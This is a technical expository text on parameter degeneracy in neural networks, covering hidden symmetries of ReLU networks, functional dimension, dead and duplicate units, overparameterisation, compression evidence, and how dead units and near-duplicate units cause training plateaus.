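In most identifiability theorems, two networks count as the same function only if their outputs agree on all inputs. A network that meets the conditions for having no hidden symmetries under this definition may still have many on the data it receives. For example, if a corner pixel is black (zero) in every image of a digit, the hundred weights connected to it can take any values without changing the network's output on those images, though every one of them matters when all inputs are considered.

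The Fisher matrix averages over the data distribution, so whether it is degenerate depends on whether different parameters give the same outputs on inputs from that distribution. If x follows a standard normal distribution rather than staying between −2 and 2, ReLU(x − 5) is active for about one example in 3.5 million. The unit is no longer dead, but removing it would leave the network's outputs unchanged on almost any data set.

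Agreement on the training set alone is an even weaker condition. Suppose the inputs range from −2 to 2 but the largest training example is 1.8. The unit 100·ReLU(x − 1.9) is off on every training example, so it has no effect on the training loss, but it adds as much as 10 to the output on new inputs between 1.9 and 2. It would affect the loss if the training set included an example at 1.95.

### Functional dimension

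The functional dimension at a given parameter setting is the number of independent ways that small parameter changes can change the function. For any set of input points, the derivatives of the output with respect to every parameter at each point form a matrix, and the functional dimension is the largest rank that this matrix can have over all sets of points. With Gaussian noise, it equals the rank of the Fisher matrix if the points can be any inputs that the data distribution produces.

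A network with one unit, q·ReLU(wx + b) + c, has four parameters. On inputs between −2 and 2, its functional dimension depends on where the threshold lies.

| Unit | State | Functional dimension | Free directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·ReLU(x − 1) | fold inside the range | 3 | 1 |
| 2·ReLU(x + 3) | always on | 2 | 2 |
| 2·ReLU(x − 5) | dead | 1 | 3 |

The one free direction in the top row is rescaling. Since every hidden unit can be rescaled, the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A parameter setting whose functional dimension is below this maximum has additional flat directions.

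Grigsby and colleagues used this to estimate how often random networks have hidden symmetries. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 settings from the bell curves commonly used to initialise ReLU networks, with small random biases, and computed the rank at many random inputs. All the networks had a single output and hidden layers as wide as the input. With three hidden layers (depth 4, because they count the output layer), the share that reached the maximum rank was 25% at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five hidden layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%.

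These figures match the trend with depth described earlier, but the effect of width is less simple. When they kept the number of inputs at 5 and widened only the hidden layers, the share that reached the maximum fell slightly, so the improvement in the main experiment seems to depend on having more inputs. To explain this, they conjecture that folds from neighbouring layers are more likely to cross in a higher-dimensional input space, and that these crossings help to determine the weights. The method can miss folds that none of the sampled inputs reach, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

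The ranks that fell short of the maximum often did so by a multiple of roughly the width. Grigsby and colleagues doubt that dead units explain this, because a dead unit should lower the rank by about twice the width, once for its incoming weights and once for its outgoing ones. That is correct for most layers, but these networks have one output, so a dead unit in the last hidden layer has a single outgoing weight and lowers the rank by only the width plus one. Dead units in that layer could therefore account for at least some of the pattern.

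### Which three-layer networks have hidden symmetries?

Gegenfurtner and colleagues replaced such estimates with an exact answer for one family of networks. These networks have two hidden layers and an output layer, and the first hidden layer has at least two units but no more units than there are inputs. The answer applies when the weights are generic, meaning free of accidental alignments and cancellations, as almost all weight settings are.

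With so few units in the first layer, its outputs can take every combination of non-negative values. The signs of the second layer's weights and biases then settle the matter. A generic setting has hidden symmetries exactly when at least one of the following is true:

- some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is dead;
- some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on;
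- one first-layer unit has positive weights to the whole second layer, and all other weights and biases into that layer are negative, so its fold is hidden.

They derive bounds on the share of parameter space without hidden symmetries. With two units in each hidden layer, the share is between 38% and 77%, and with ten it is between 99.0% and 99.5%. Counting the sign patterns directly gives the exact share. Two second-layer units, each with two weights and a bias, have 2⁶ = 64 patterns, of which 34 avoid all three conditions, so the share is 53%. With five units per layer, it is 85%.

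That 85% is far above the 25% that Grigsby and colleagues measured at width 5 with one more hidden layer. Part of the gap may come from their use of a finite sample of inputs, but depth also creates redundancy. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that a network with three hidden layers can have hidden symmetries even if there are none in the first and second layers together or in the second and third together.

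A small example shows how this can happen. Let a₁ and a₂ be the outputs of the first layer, and let the second layer compute

h₁ = ReLU(2a₁ + a₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂ − 1).

The first layer's outputs, a₁ and a₂, are never negative, so h₂ is never larger than h₁, and a third-layer unit that computes ReLU(h₂ − h₁ − 1) is dead. Someone who studied only the second and third layers, and allowed any numbers as inputs, would miss this, because the unit outputs 3 when a₁ = 0 and a₂ = −5.

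This makes deep ReLU networks harder to analyse than networks with polynomial activations, where checking neighbouring pairs of layers can be enough to establish identifiability. Gegenfurtner and colleagues do have an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two generic settings of their three-layer family compute the same function. They expect the problem to become much harder if the first layer is wider than the input, because the layer's outputs then form a more complicated set.

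### Most architectures also have settings without hidden symmetries

Also in May 2026, Grillo and Montúfar, two of the same authors, published a result that may seem to conflict with this. They prove that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, some region of parameter space with positive volume contains only identifiable settings, where the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. This covers many architectures that the earlier theorems left out.

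Their proof builds a suitable network one layer at a time. Within a chosen region of input space, the folds of each new layer run almost parallel to one another and cross all the folds of the layer before. At least one unit in each layer is on at every point of the region, so every fold affects the network's output. The bends at these crossings then show which layer each fold belongs to, as in the earlier proofs. Small changes to the weights preserve this arrangement, so it holds throughout a region of weight space. The last step rules out non-generic weight settings that compute the same function.

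The maximum functional dimension of each of these architectures is therefore exactly the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For the digit classifier without its softmax, that is 79,510 − 100 = 79,410.

The two results are compatible because "most" in the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper refers to architectures. They show that each of these architectures has some identifiable settings, but leave open how much of its parameter space those settings fill. In the three-layer network with two units in each hidden layer, 53% of parameter space is identifiable, so both kinds of setting are common in a single architecture. Grillo and Montúfar also construct regions of non-identifiable settings for networks with at least two outputs and at least four units in the last hidden layer. In these regions, two of those hidden units are always on and can be replaced by combinations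 of each other without changing the network's function, even though no smaller version of the network computes that function.

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann's theorem implies that a network with no removable units is identifiable. This does not extend to deep ReLU networks, which may have continuous hidden symmetries even when they have no removable units.

### From random weights to trained ones

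In wide layers, random weights rarely satisfy the sign conditions. A unit with 100 non-negative inputs has 101 signs, for 100 weights and a bias, and the chance that all of them are negative is about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Any dead units in a wide trained network are therefore there because training moved the weights or because the data cover only part of what the earlier layers could produce. The percentages that Grigsby and colleagues report come from small networks at initialisation, so they are not estimates for a trained language model. Grigsby and colleagues leave the question of how functional dimension changes during training to future work.

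In principle, researchers can count the inactive units in a trained network by running it on a large data set and recording which units never switch on. The count can be misleading, partly because a unit may be off most of the time without being dead. A layer in which 95% of the units are off for any given token could have no dead units if different tokens switch on different units. Only a unit that is off for every token has entirely free weights.

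The size of the data set also affects which units look dead. A unit that responds to one token in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of staying off throughout a sample of 10,000 tokens, and so looking dead. Removing it would change the network's output on the rare tokens that activate it. But those tokens contribute little to the average loss, so the loss is nearly flat in the directions of that unit's weights, almost as it would be for a dead unit, even if the unit does something useful.

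Dead units could explain high redundancy on their own only if there were many of them. If 1% of a network's units are dead and have the usual number of weights, they make about 1% of its parameters free. That is a larger share than rescaling frees in the digit classifier, but it is still small.

### GELU and SwiGLU

Many transformers use smooth activations instead of the ReLU. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, which is used inside SwiGLU, multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. Both are close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z, but neither is exactly zero over a whole range.

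Using GELU instead of ReLU removes the solid regions of equivalent parameter settings that dead ReLU units create. If two GELU networks agree exactly on any interval of inputs, however short, they agree everywhere, because they are analytic functions, a class of smooth functions that cannot match on one stretch and differ on another. For these networks, equality on a bounded range therefore implies equality on all inputs.

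In practice a unit can still be so nearly off that its weights hardly matter, but how far below its threshold it must be depends on the activation. Suppose a unit's input is −5 or lower on all the data, its outgoing weight is 1 and the noise has variance 1. With GELU, the unit's output is at most about 0.0000014 in size. Deleting the unit would lower the expected log-likelihood by at most 10⁻¹² per example, so it would take around a trillion examples to lower it by 1, and the unit is practically as redundant as a dead ReLU. With SiLU, the output can reach 0.033 in size, and about 1,800 examples could be enough. A SiLU unit has to be much further below its threshold to be as redundant, since even at −10 or lower it would take only around ten million examples.

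Turning a unit round still works exactly. GELU satisfies GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, because the probabilities of falling below z and below −z add up to one, and SiLU satisfies the same identity. One can therefore replace ReLU with GELU throughout the earlier example:

GELU(x − 1) + GELU(−x − 1) + 2 = GELU(1 − x) + GELU(x + 1).

The identity also shows that a GELU unit far above its threshold differs from a linear function only by the output of its reversed copy, which is close to zero. So always-on units can still mix with one another and absorb the linear terms from reversed units, with tiny errors.

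SwiGLU changes this because its gated units compute u·SiLU(v), where u and v are both weighted sums. Reversing the sign of v changes the unit's output by u·v, which is quadratic in the inputs, so ordinary linear terms cannot compensate for it. Other gated units could, if the products left by their own reversals cancelled it. When u and v are both large and positive on all the data, the unit computes approximately u·v, so swapping them barely changes the output. A gated unit whose v is always very negative is nearly off, as before, but its output also grows with u, so a large u can make that output significant again.

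## What do surplus units and surplus parameters add?

Units beyond those the task needs create redundancy with any activation function and wherever the thresholds lie. This redundancy grows with the number of spare units, so it can be far larger than the fraction of a percent that rescaling contributes. A network with more parameters than training examples also has many solutions, but they may compute different functions.

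### Spare units

Take the target 2·ReLU(x − 1) and a network with two hidden units. One unit can compute the target on its own, and the other is redundant in any of these cases:

- Its outgoing weight is zero. Its incoming weight and bias can then take any values.
- Its incoming weight is zero. It then outputs a constant, which the network's output constant can cancel, so its outgoing weight can take any value.
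- It has the same incoming weight and bias as the first unit. The two outgoing weights can then take any values that add up to 2.

*Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) defines versions of all three for networks of any depth. In *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023), Farrugia-Roberts uses Sussmann's theorem to explain that the list is complete for tanh networks with one hidden layer once it includes copies with reversed signs. ReLU networks have further cases, such as the dead and always-on units described in the previous section.

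If k units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters:

q₁·ReLU(z) + … + qₖ·ReLU(z) = (q₁ + … + qₖ)·ReLU(z).

Fixing the sum leaves k − 1 of these numbers free, so k copies of a unit have a (k − 1)-dimensional family of equivalent settings. With M outputs, the family has (k − 1)·M dimensions.

Every wider network of the same depth can therefore represent a given network in many ways. Fukumizu and colleagues point out that polynomials are different. A cubic can represent a given quadratic in only one way, with its x³ coefficient equal to zero and its other coefficients equal to the quadratic's.

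The number of free parameters depends on how a unit is redundant. A hidden unit in the digit classifier has 795 parameters. If its ten outgoing weights are zero, the other 785 are free. If it duplicates another unit, it adds only 11 free directions, ten from dividing the outgoing weights between the two units and one from rescaling the duplicate. Forty units with zero outgoing weights would free 31,400 parameters, 39% of the network's total.

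Duplicates are flatter than their 11 directions suggest. An example is the network 2·ReLU(x − s) + 2·ReLU(x − t), with target 4·ReLU(x) and inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2. Moving both thresholds from 0 to 0.01 gives a mean squared error of about 0.0008. Moving one to 0.01 and the other to −0.01 gives an error about 1,200 times smaller, because the two changes cancel except between the thresholds. When the thresholds move apart like this, the error grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, or with the fourth power if the units are tanh.

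Fukumizu and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds to first order for all the incoming weights of smooth units if the copies' outgoing weights are proportional to each other. The same calculation works for ReLU units away from their thresholds. A duplicate unit in the digit classifier can therefore add 795 zero eigenvalues to the Fisher matrix, as many as the duplicate has parameters, even though moving along most of the corresponding directions changes the function slightly.

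### How one extra unit joins separate solutions

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, show how all these families fit together. They assume that some network fits the target exactly, and that the smallest such network has unique weights apart from the order of its units. Their networks with one hidden layer have no biases and use a smooth activation. They leave out ReLU because its rescalings would need separate treatment.

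In the smallest case, a single unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 computes the target, and the network has two units. Its parameters are the incoming weights w₁ and w₂ and the outgoing weights a₁ and a₂. If the activation has no symmetries of its own, the solutions (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂) form three lines:

- (2, anything, 3, 0), where the second unit is spare;
- (anything, 2, 0, 3), where the first unit is spare;
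- (2, 2, a, 3 − a) for any a, where the units are duplicates.

The third line meets the first at (2, 2, 3, 0) and the second at (2, 2, 0, 3), so the solutions form one connected set. At these two points, the set is singular in the geometric sense as well as the statistical one.

Now let the target need two units, A and B. A network with two units has two isolated solutions, which differ only in the order of the units. A third unit makes it possible to get from one to the other without ever changing the function:

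| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | spare |
| After one transfer | spare | B | A |
| After two transfers | B | spare | A |
| After three transfers | B | A | spare |

Each transfer has two stages. First, the spare unit's incoming weights move to match those of the unit it will replace, which doesn't change the network's output because the spare unit's outgoing weight is zero. Then the outgoing weight moves gradually from the old unit to the new one, leaving the old unit spare. A series of transfers can swap two units this way, just as an empty third glass lets one swap the contents of two others. The same moves work for ReLU units.

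For this network, Şimşek and colleagues count twelve flat sets of solutions. Six have a spare unit with zero outgoing weight, one for each order of A, B and the spare. The other six have a duplicate, since either A or B can appear twice and the remaining unit can be in any of three positions. Each set touches two others, so the twelve form a closed ring. In general, one spare unit beside r necessary ones gives (r + 1)! sets with a zero outgoing weight and r·(r + 1)!/2 with a duplicate, and all of them are connected. With three necessary units, there are 24 and 36, or 60 in total. In a deeper network, adding one unit to every hidden layer is enough to connect all the reordered copies of the smallest solution.

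Two or more spare units can also cancel each other, for example when two units have identical incoming weights and their outgoing weights are 5 and −5. Şimşek and colleagues prove that no other solutions exist if the inputs cover the whole input space and the activation function meets a technical condition. The sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU) do not meet this condition because they have extra symmetries.

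They also tested whether training reaches such solutions. They generated data from a network with four hidden units, using an activation that meets the condition, and trained 50 networks with ten hidden units each. All 50 fitted the data almost perfectly, with losses below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group with no effect on the output. Of the units in these groups, 34 had a zero outgoing weight and 54 were in cancelling pairs. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) cites a 2024 study with a similar result, in which the weights of oversized networks clustered around those of the smallest adequate network.

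Training reached these solutions, although random weights would never produce them. But the experiment favoured this result, because the data contained no noise, a small network could fit them exactly, and the optimiser ran until almost no error remained. Real data sets seldom come from a small network, so a larger network can usually reduce its loss a little by using its spare units.

### Critical points of smaller networks

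Wider networks also contain the critical points of narrower ones. A critical point is a parameter setting where the gradient of the loss is zero. It may be a minimum, or a saddle from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

Splitting a unit preserves critical points. If a unit with outgoing weight q is replaced by two copies with outgoing weights αq and (1 − α)q, the network computes the same function. The slope of the loss with respect to each copy's outgoing weight is therefore still zero. The slopes with respect to the copies' incoming weights are α and 1 − α times the original ones, so they are also zero. This holds for every α, so a single critical point becomes a line of them, as Fukumizu and Amari showed in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1999). Adding a unit with zero outgoing weight and arbitrary incoming weights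 doesn't generally preserve a critical point, because giving the unit a small outgoing weight may reduce the error.

*Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to fully connected networks of any depth. Adding K units turns a critical point into a flat K-dimensional set of critical points, unless all the outgoing weights in a layer are zero. A longer paper, *Embedding Principle* (2021), states the general theorem that for any critical point of a network, a wider network has a critical point with the same output function, whatever the data, loss and activation. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a two-unit network to a minimum and split one unit into two and then three copies. Each split added one zero and one negative eigenvalue to the matrix of second derivatives, so the minimum became a saddle.

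That change is common but not universal. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that a ReLU network's minimum remains a minimum if the added units are inactive, whereas duplicating a unit gives a saddle under mild conditions. According to *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), splitting a unit that affects the output tends to produce saddles unless the shares follow particular patterns, while splitting a locally flat or constant unit can preserve a minimum. The next section covers how such saddles and plateaus affect training speed.

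Şimşek and colleagues count the flat sets in which a wide network repeats such critical points, and compare that count with the number of sets that make up its solutions. If the target needs 100 units and the network has 101, each critical point of the 99-unit network reappears in about 24 flat sets for every set of solutions. With 1,000 units, it reappears in fewer than one flat set for every 20,000 sets of solutions. These ratios ignore the size of the sets, so they don't give the probability that training ends at such a critical point.

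### More parameters than training targets

A network can also be overparameterised relative to its data. Suppose it has P parameters and n training examples, each with one number to predict. For zero training loss, the parameters must satisfy n equations, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and each equation usually removes one dimension from the space of solutions. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that the zero-loss settings generically form a smooth set of dimension P − n.

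For example, let the network be f(x) = q·ReLU(x − s), with parameters q and s, and let the only training example be y = 1 at x = 2. Zero loss requires q(2 − s) = 1, which defines a curve of dimension 2 − 1 = 1 in the parameter plane. Both s = 1, q = 1 and s = 0, q = ½ lie on this curve, but at x = 4 the first setting predicts 3 and the second predicts 2. Adding a second example, y = 3 at x = 4, would leave only the first setting with zero loss.

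Cooper's theorem requires P to exceed n, all inputs to be distinct, and the output to vary smoothly with the parameters, which strictly speaking excludes ReLU. "Generically" means the result may hold only after an arbitrarily small change to the targets. The set of zero-loss solutions may also be empty, though Cooper rules this out for feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least n units and whose activation is zero for negative inputs and rises smoothly for positive ones. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) suggests that much narrower networks should have zero-loss solutions too.

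With b outputs, each example gives b equations, so the solution set has dimension P − bn. If the digit classifier used a smooth activation and squared error on its ten outputs, 1,000 images would give 10,000 equations, and any exact solutions would form a set of dimension 79,510 − 10,000 = 69,510. The full 60,000 images would give 600,000 equations, so there would generally be no exact solution, even though the network has more parameters than images.

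Allowing small changes to the targets matters when the data come from a simple function. The network q·ReLU(wx) fits the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2) exactly whenever wq = 1. With two parameters and two examples, P − n is zero, yet the solutions form a curve. If the second target becomes 2.001, there are no solutions. The curve is the valley from the earlier one-unit example, and more data from the same function would not remove it. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish degeneracy that depends on the size of the data set from degeneracy that comes from splitting units.

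Cooper's solutions are therefore redundant with respect to the training loss, but they may compute different functions. Parameter settings can even have equal loss while producing different outputs on the training examples. If the right answer is 0, predicting 1 and predicting −1 give the same squared error. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem with a "behavioral loss", the average squared distance between a changed network's outputs and the original's on the training inputs. It is zero only if the outputs match on every training input. But two networks that fit all the training targets exactly also match on every training input, so telling them apart requires other inputs.

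Cooper remarks that networks commonly have orders of magnitude more parameters than data points. But large language models usually have fewer parameters than training tokens, so any severe degeneracy in them must come mainly from the map between parameters and functions, or from functions that perform almost equally well.

### Nearly redundant units

Trained weights are rarely exactly equal or exactly zero, so it is useful to know whether a network is close to one with a redundant unit. Farrugia-Roberts studies this for tanh networks with one hidden layer, defining the rank of a parameter setting as the smallest number of hidden units that can compute the same function. To find the rank, one removes units with zero incoming weights, merges duplicate units (including those whose outputs differ only in sign), removes any merged unit whose outgoing weight is zero, and counts the units that remain.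 Most of the computation is sorting the units, so it is fast even for very wide layers.

He then defines the proximate rank, the lowest rank reachable by changing each parameter by at most a tolerance ε. This is much harder to find, because it depends on how the units are grouped. For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and three units have the same incoming weight and biases of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Moving the outer two biases to 1.1 makes all three units identical. But a simple procedure that groups the first unit with every unit within 0.1 of it would leave out the third and count two groups instead of one.

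In this example only the biases differ, so sorting them would solve the problem. In general the incoming weights can differ too, so each unit is a point in the plane, and the task is to cover all the points with as few squares of a fixed size as possible. Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most a given number is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

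He cautions against reading too much into this result, because the proof uses specially constructed weights and trained networks may be easy cases. His fast algorithm gives an upper bound on the proximate rank, so a low bound proves that a smaller network is nearby, but a high bound doesn't rule one out.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks come close to smaller ones. Farrugia-Roberts cites a 2021 study by Casper and colleagues, who found many units with weak or correlated outputs and could remove or merge them with little effect on performance. Zhang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 400 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from small weights. When the loss was falling very slowly, they discarded units with very small weights and found that the rest formed 58 groups with similar incoming weights. They replaced each group with a single unit, and after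 a few steps of training the smaller network chose the same digit as the original on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images. They made this comparison partway through training, so the finished network may have been less redundant.

### What compression can show

A network can be compressible without being degenerate. Engineers routinely make networks smaller with little loss of performance, which is often taken as a sign of redundancy, but different compression methods test different properties.

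Pruning sets weights to zero. If pruning a single weight does little harm, that shows only that zero is an acceptable value for it. In the straight-line model y = a + bx, for example, setting a fitted slope of b = 0.001 to zero barely changes predictions for moderate values of x, but the model is regular, and changing b to 1 would ruin the fit. Pruning an entire unit is more informative, because once its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. The lottery ticket experiments mentioned earlier involve retraining, so they don't show whether the full trained network is close to any smaller one in parameter space.

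Low-rank compression replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but if its rank is 100, 143,600 numbers are enough to describe it. Low rank alone doesn't make the matrix degenerate, since changing any entry may still alter the output. But if the inputs to the matrix stay within a 100-dimensional subspace, the matrix can change in 513,024 independent directions without affecting any output. Bushnaq and colleagues list this kind of dependence among a layer's activations as one of three internal sources of degeneracy.

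Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, such as the 16 available with four bits. If the network still performs well, the loss is insensitive to small changes in all the weights at once. But a regular model with a wide, shallow minimum would pass the same test. A better test of degeneracy is to measure how much finer the rounding must become as the tolerated increase in loss shrinks. Making the increase 100 times smaller requires steps ten times finer where the loss grows with the square of the distance from the minimum, about three times finer where it grows with the fourth power, and no finer in an exactly flat direction.

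*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects compression to degeneracy more directly. It uses the minimum description length principle, which scores a model by the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then use it to describe the data. If a larger share of parameter space is good enough, it takes fewer bits to specify an acceptable setting. The paper proves that, for singular models, the extra length of a suitable code depends on the local learning coefficient, which is the learning coefficient near one solution. In experiments on the Pythia language models, estimates of this coefficient are closely correlated, in some cases linearly, with how well the models withstand quantisation, factorisation and other kinds of compression.

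This is better evidence than compression alone, because it includes a separate estimate of degeneracy and a theoretical reason for the link. But a correlation across models could also arise if both quantities depend on something else, such as how much each model has learned. The correlation also doesn't show where the degeneracy comes from, which might be duplicated units, inactive units, dependent activations or a source not yet described.

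## How can degeneracy slow or stall training?

Training slows or stalls when gradient descent reaches a point on a fibre where the gradient is zero or tiny but the loss is still high. The loss can also be steeper around some settings on a fibre than around others, so a step size that suits one setting may be far too large for another. A flat direction by itself does not slow training, because moving along a fibre never changes the loss.

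### Dead units get no gradient

Take a unit with input z = w·x + b and outgoing weight q, in a network with one hidden layer and one output. Let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on a given example. When z is positive, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = e·q·x, ∂L/∂b = e·q and ∂L/∂q = e·z.

When z is negative, all three gradients are zero. Training averages these gradients over the examples, so a unit that is dead on the training set has a gradient of exactly zero, however large the errors are.

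Suppose the target is ReLU(x) for inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the network starts as ReLU(x − 5) + c. Training can change only the constant c, which settles at 0.5, the average of the target. The mean squared error stays at about 0.42, although the same architecture could fit the target exactly.

One bad gradient step can leave a ReLU unit inactive on every input. Suppose a unit outputs q·max(0, w·x + b), with x between 0 and 2, and the loss is half the squared error. The parameters start at w = 1, b = 0 and q = 1. An example at x = 2 with a wrong label of −8 gives an error of 10, so the gradients for w, b and q are 20, 10 and 20. With a learning rate of 0.2, the step changes the parameters to −3, −2 and −3. The ReLU's input is now −3x − 2, which is negative over the whole range, so the unit's output and gradients are zero. Weight decay that shrinks w and b by the same factor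 cannot reactivate the unit, because it leaves the sign of w·x + b unchanged.

A dead unit can recover only if its inputs change. For a unit in the first layer, this requires new data. For a unit in a deeper layer, earlier units may still be learning through other paths, and their outputs may change enough to reactivate it. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, distinguish tentative from permanent death. They call a network trainable if it has few enough permanently dead units for its task.

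If every unit in a hidden layer is dead, the network outputs a constant. *Dying ReLU and Initialization* (Lu, Shin and colleagues, 2019) calls a network "born dead" when this is true before training. Gradient methods can then only adjust that constant, which for squared error ends up at the mean of the targets.

The chance of this is easy to bound. If the initial weights come from a distribution symmetric around zero, any one unit is off at a given input with probability ½. A layer of N units is entirely off at that input with probability 2⁻ᴺ. A network with L layers, of which L − 1 are hidden, therefore passes a signal at that input with probability (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)ᴸ⁻¹, and the chance that it is born dead is at most

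1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)ᴸ⁻¹.

For ten layers, this bound is 92% at width 2, 70% at width 3, 25% at width 5 and 0.9% at width 10. Lu and colleagues' simulations give about 60% at width 3 and less than 1% at width 10. At any fixed width, the probability of being born dead tends to one as the network gets deeper. By the formula in Rister and Rubin's *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020), 14 units per layer are enough for a 99% chance that a 100-layer network starts alive, and 17 are enough for 1,000 layers.

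Lu and colleagues trained ten-layer networks of width 2 to compute |x|, which two ReLU units can represent exactly. They compared the standard He initialisation, which draws weights from a bell curve centred on zero, with their own, which ensures that each unit after the first layer has at least one positive incoming weight or bias, chosen at random. The table shows the outcomes of 1,000 runs with each initialisation.

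| Initialisation | Constant output | Partly fitted | Target learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 93.6% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| One positive parameter per unit | 40.3% | 22.4% | 37.3% |

Some of these networks started alive but collapsed later. This happened in 5.6% of all runs with He initialisation and 18.3% with the new one. The second figure is higher only because more networks started alive with the new initialisation. Of the networks that started alive, about 47% collapsed with He initialisation and 23% with the new one.

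The comparison keeps the architecture, the data and the optimiser fixed, so it is good evidence that dead layers cause failures in very narrow networks. The test is imperfect because the new scheme also changes the size and spread of the weights. Rister and Rubin propose a gentler change, which flips the signs of some initial weights so that at least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the data points stay alive in a k-layer network. Each weight on its own keeps its original distribution.

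Networks of ordinary width hardly ever start dead. When Lu and colleagues trained a two-layer network of width 1,024 on handwritten digits, their initialisation and the one they compared it with gave similar test accuracy. Theirs did better only in a network 50 layers deep and 10 units wide.

Partial inactivity is more common than complete inactivity. Douglas and Yu (*Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, 2018) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. After training, units in layers without skip connections were generally active less than half the time, and units nearer the output tended to be active less often. A unit that is active on 1% of examples learns from only that 1%. Douglas and Yu also analysed a single unit and found that dying units can converge more slowly, however the weights are initialised.

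Several standard design choices reduce the problem. Leaky ReLU keeps a small slope, such as 0.01, for negative inputs, so the gradient shrinks but does not vanish. Batch normalisation shifts each unit's input to have mean zero over the batch. If the input varies across the batch, it must then be positive for at least one example, so the unit is on for that example before any learned shift is applied.

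### Identical units stay identical

If two units have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, the formulas above give them the same gradient, so they remain duplicates throughout training. A layer whose units all started equal would never compute more than a single unit could. Random initial weights avoid exact equality, but units that are nearly equal can take a long time to separate.

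On the line of critical points that comes from splitting one unit of a smaller network, the two copies share the incoming weights u (with the bias included) and have outgoing weights αq and (1 − α)q. Now pull them apart by adding (1 − α)v to the first copy's incoming weights and subtracting αv from the second's. The first-order effects cancel. With a smooth activation φ, the loss changes to second order by

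½·α(1 − α)·vᵀAv,

where A is the average of e·q·φ″(u·x)·xxᵀ over the training examples.

Fukumizu and Amari proved that if the small network is at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, this matrix determines which points on the line are local minima, which can trap training, and which are saddles. If vᵀAv is positive for every nonzero v, the points with α between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles. If it is negative for every nonzero v, the points with α between 0 and 1 are saddles and the rest are local minima. If its sign depends on v, the whole line consists of saddles.

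The first two cases trap training in an unusual way. The network computes the same function all along the line, so its parameters can move from a local minimum to a saddle without changing its outputs. Training on one example at a time pulls the parameters towards the stable part of the line and then moves them along it at random. They escape only when they reach the unstable part. Until then the loss hardly changes, which produces a plateau in the learning curve.

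Mathematicians call a set like this stable stretch a Milnor attractor. It draws in a region of starting points with positive volume, though some points arbitrarily close to it may escape. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) notes that researchers have reported plateaus in practical training since the 1990s, and that many researchers attribute these plateaus to such attractors.

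Two features of A limit how far the result applies to modern networks. First, with a single input and no bias, A is a number, so part of the line always consists of minima unless A is zero. With hundreds of inputs, A is a large matrix and is much more likely to have both positive and negative eigenvalues, which would leave only saddles. Second, for a ReLU, φ″ is zero except at the fold, so only errors on inputs near the fold can push the copies apart.

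### How long does a plateau last?

The force separating two near-copies is proportional to the distance between them, so it starts close to zero and grows exponentially. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla calculated the whole process for a simple case. A "teacher" network labels random inputs, and a "student" network learns from a fresh example at each step. Both networks have three hidden units with an S-shaped activation, and all outgoing weights are fixed at 1. The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1.

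The student quickly reaches a state in which each of its three units resembles all three teacher units equally. For small learning rates, the student units are then almost exact copies of each other, so the network computes what one unit with a larger outgoing weight could. The error in this state is 0.0203, about 4% of the 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero, and it stays there until each student unit begins to specialise in a different teacher unit.

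The time specialisation takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) is inversely proportional to the learning rate and, for large networks, proportional to the number of hidden units. Raising the learning rate can compensate only up to a limit, because above about 5.4 divided by the number of hidden units, the student no longer converges to the correct solution.

The plateau's length also depends on how different the units are at the start. Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps between weight vectors from the range 0 to 10⁻¹². An overlap of 10⁻¹² must grow by a factor of e about 28 times to reach order 1. They point out that overlaps between independent random vectors are of order one over the square root of the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.03, which needs only three or four such steps. Their plateau is therefore much longer than it would be if the same network started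 from ordinary random weights.

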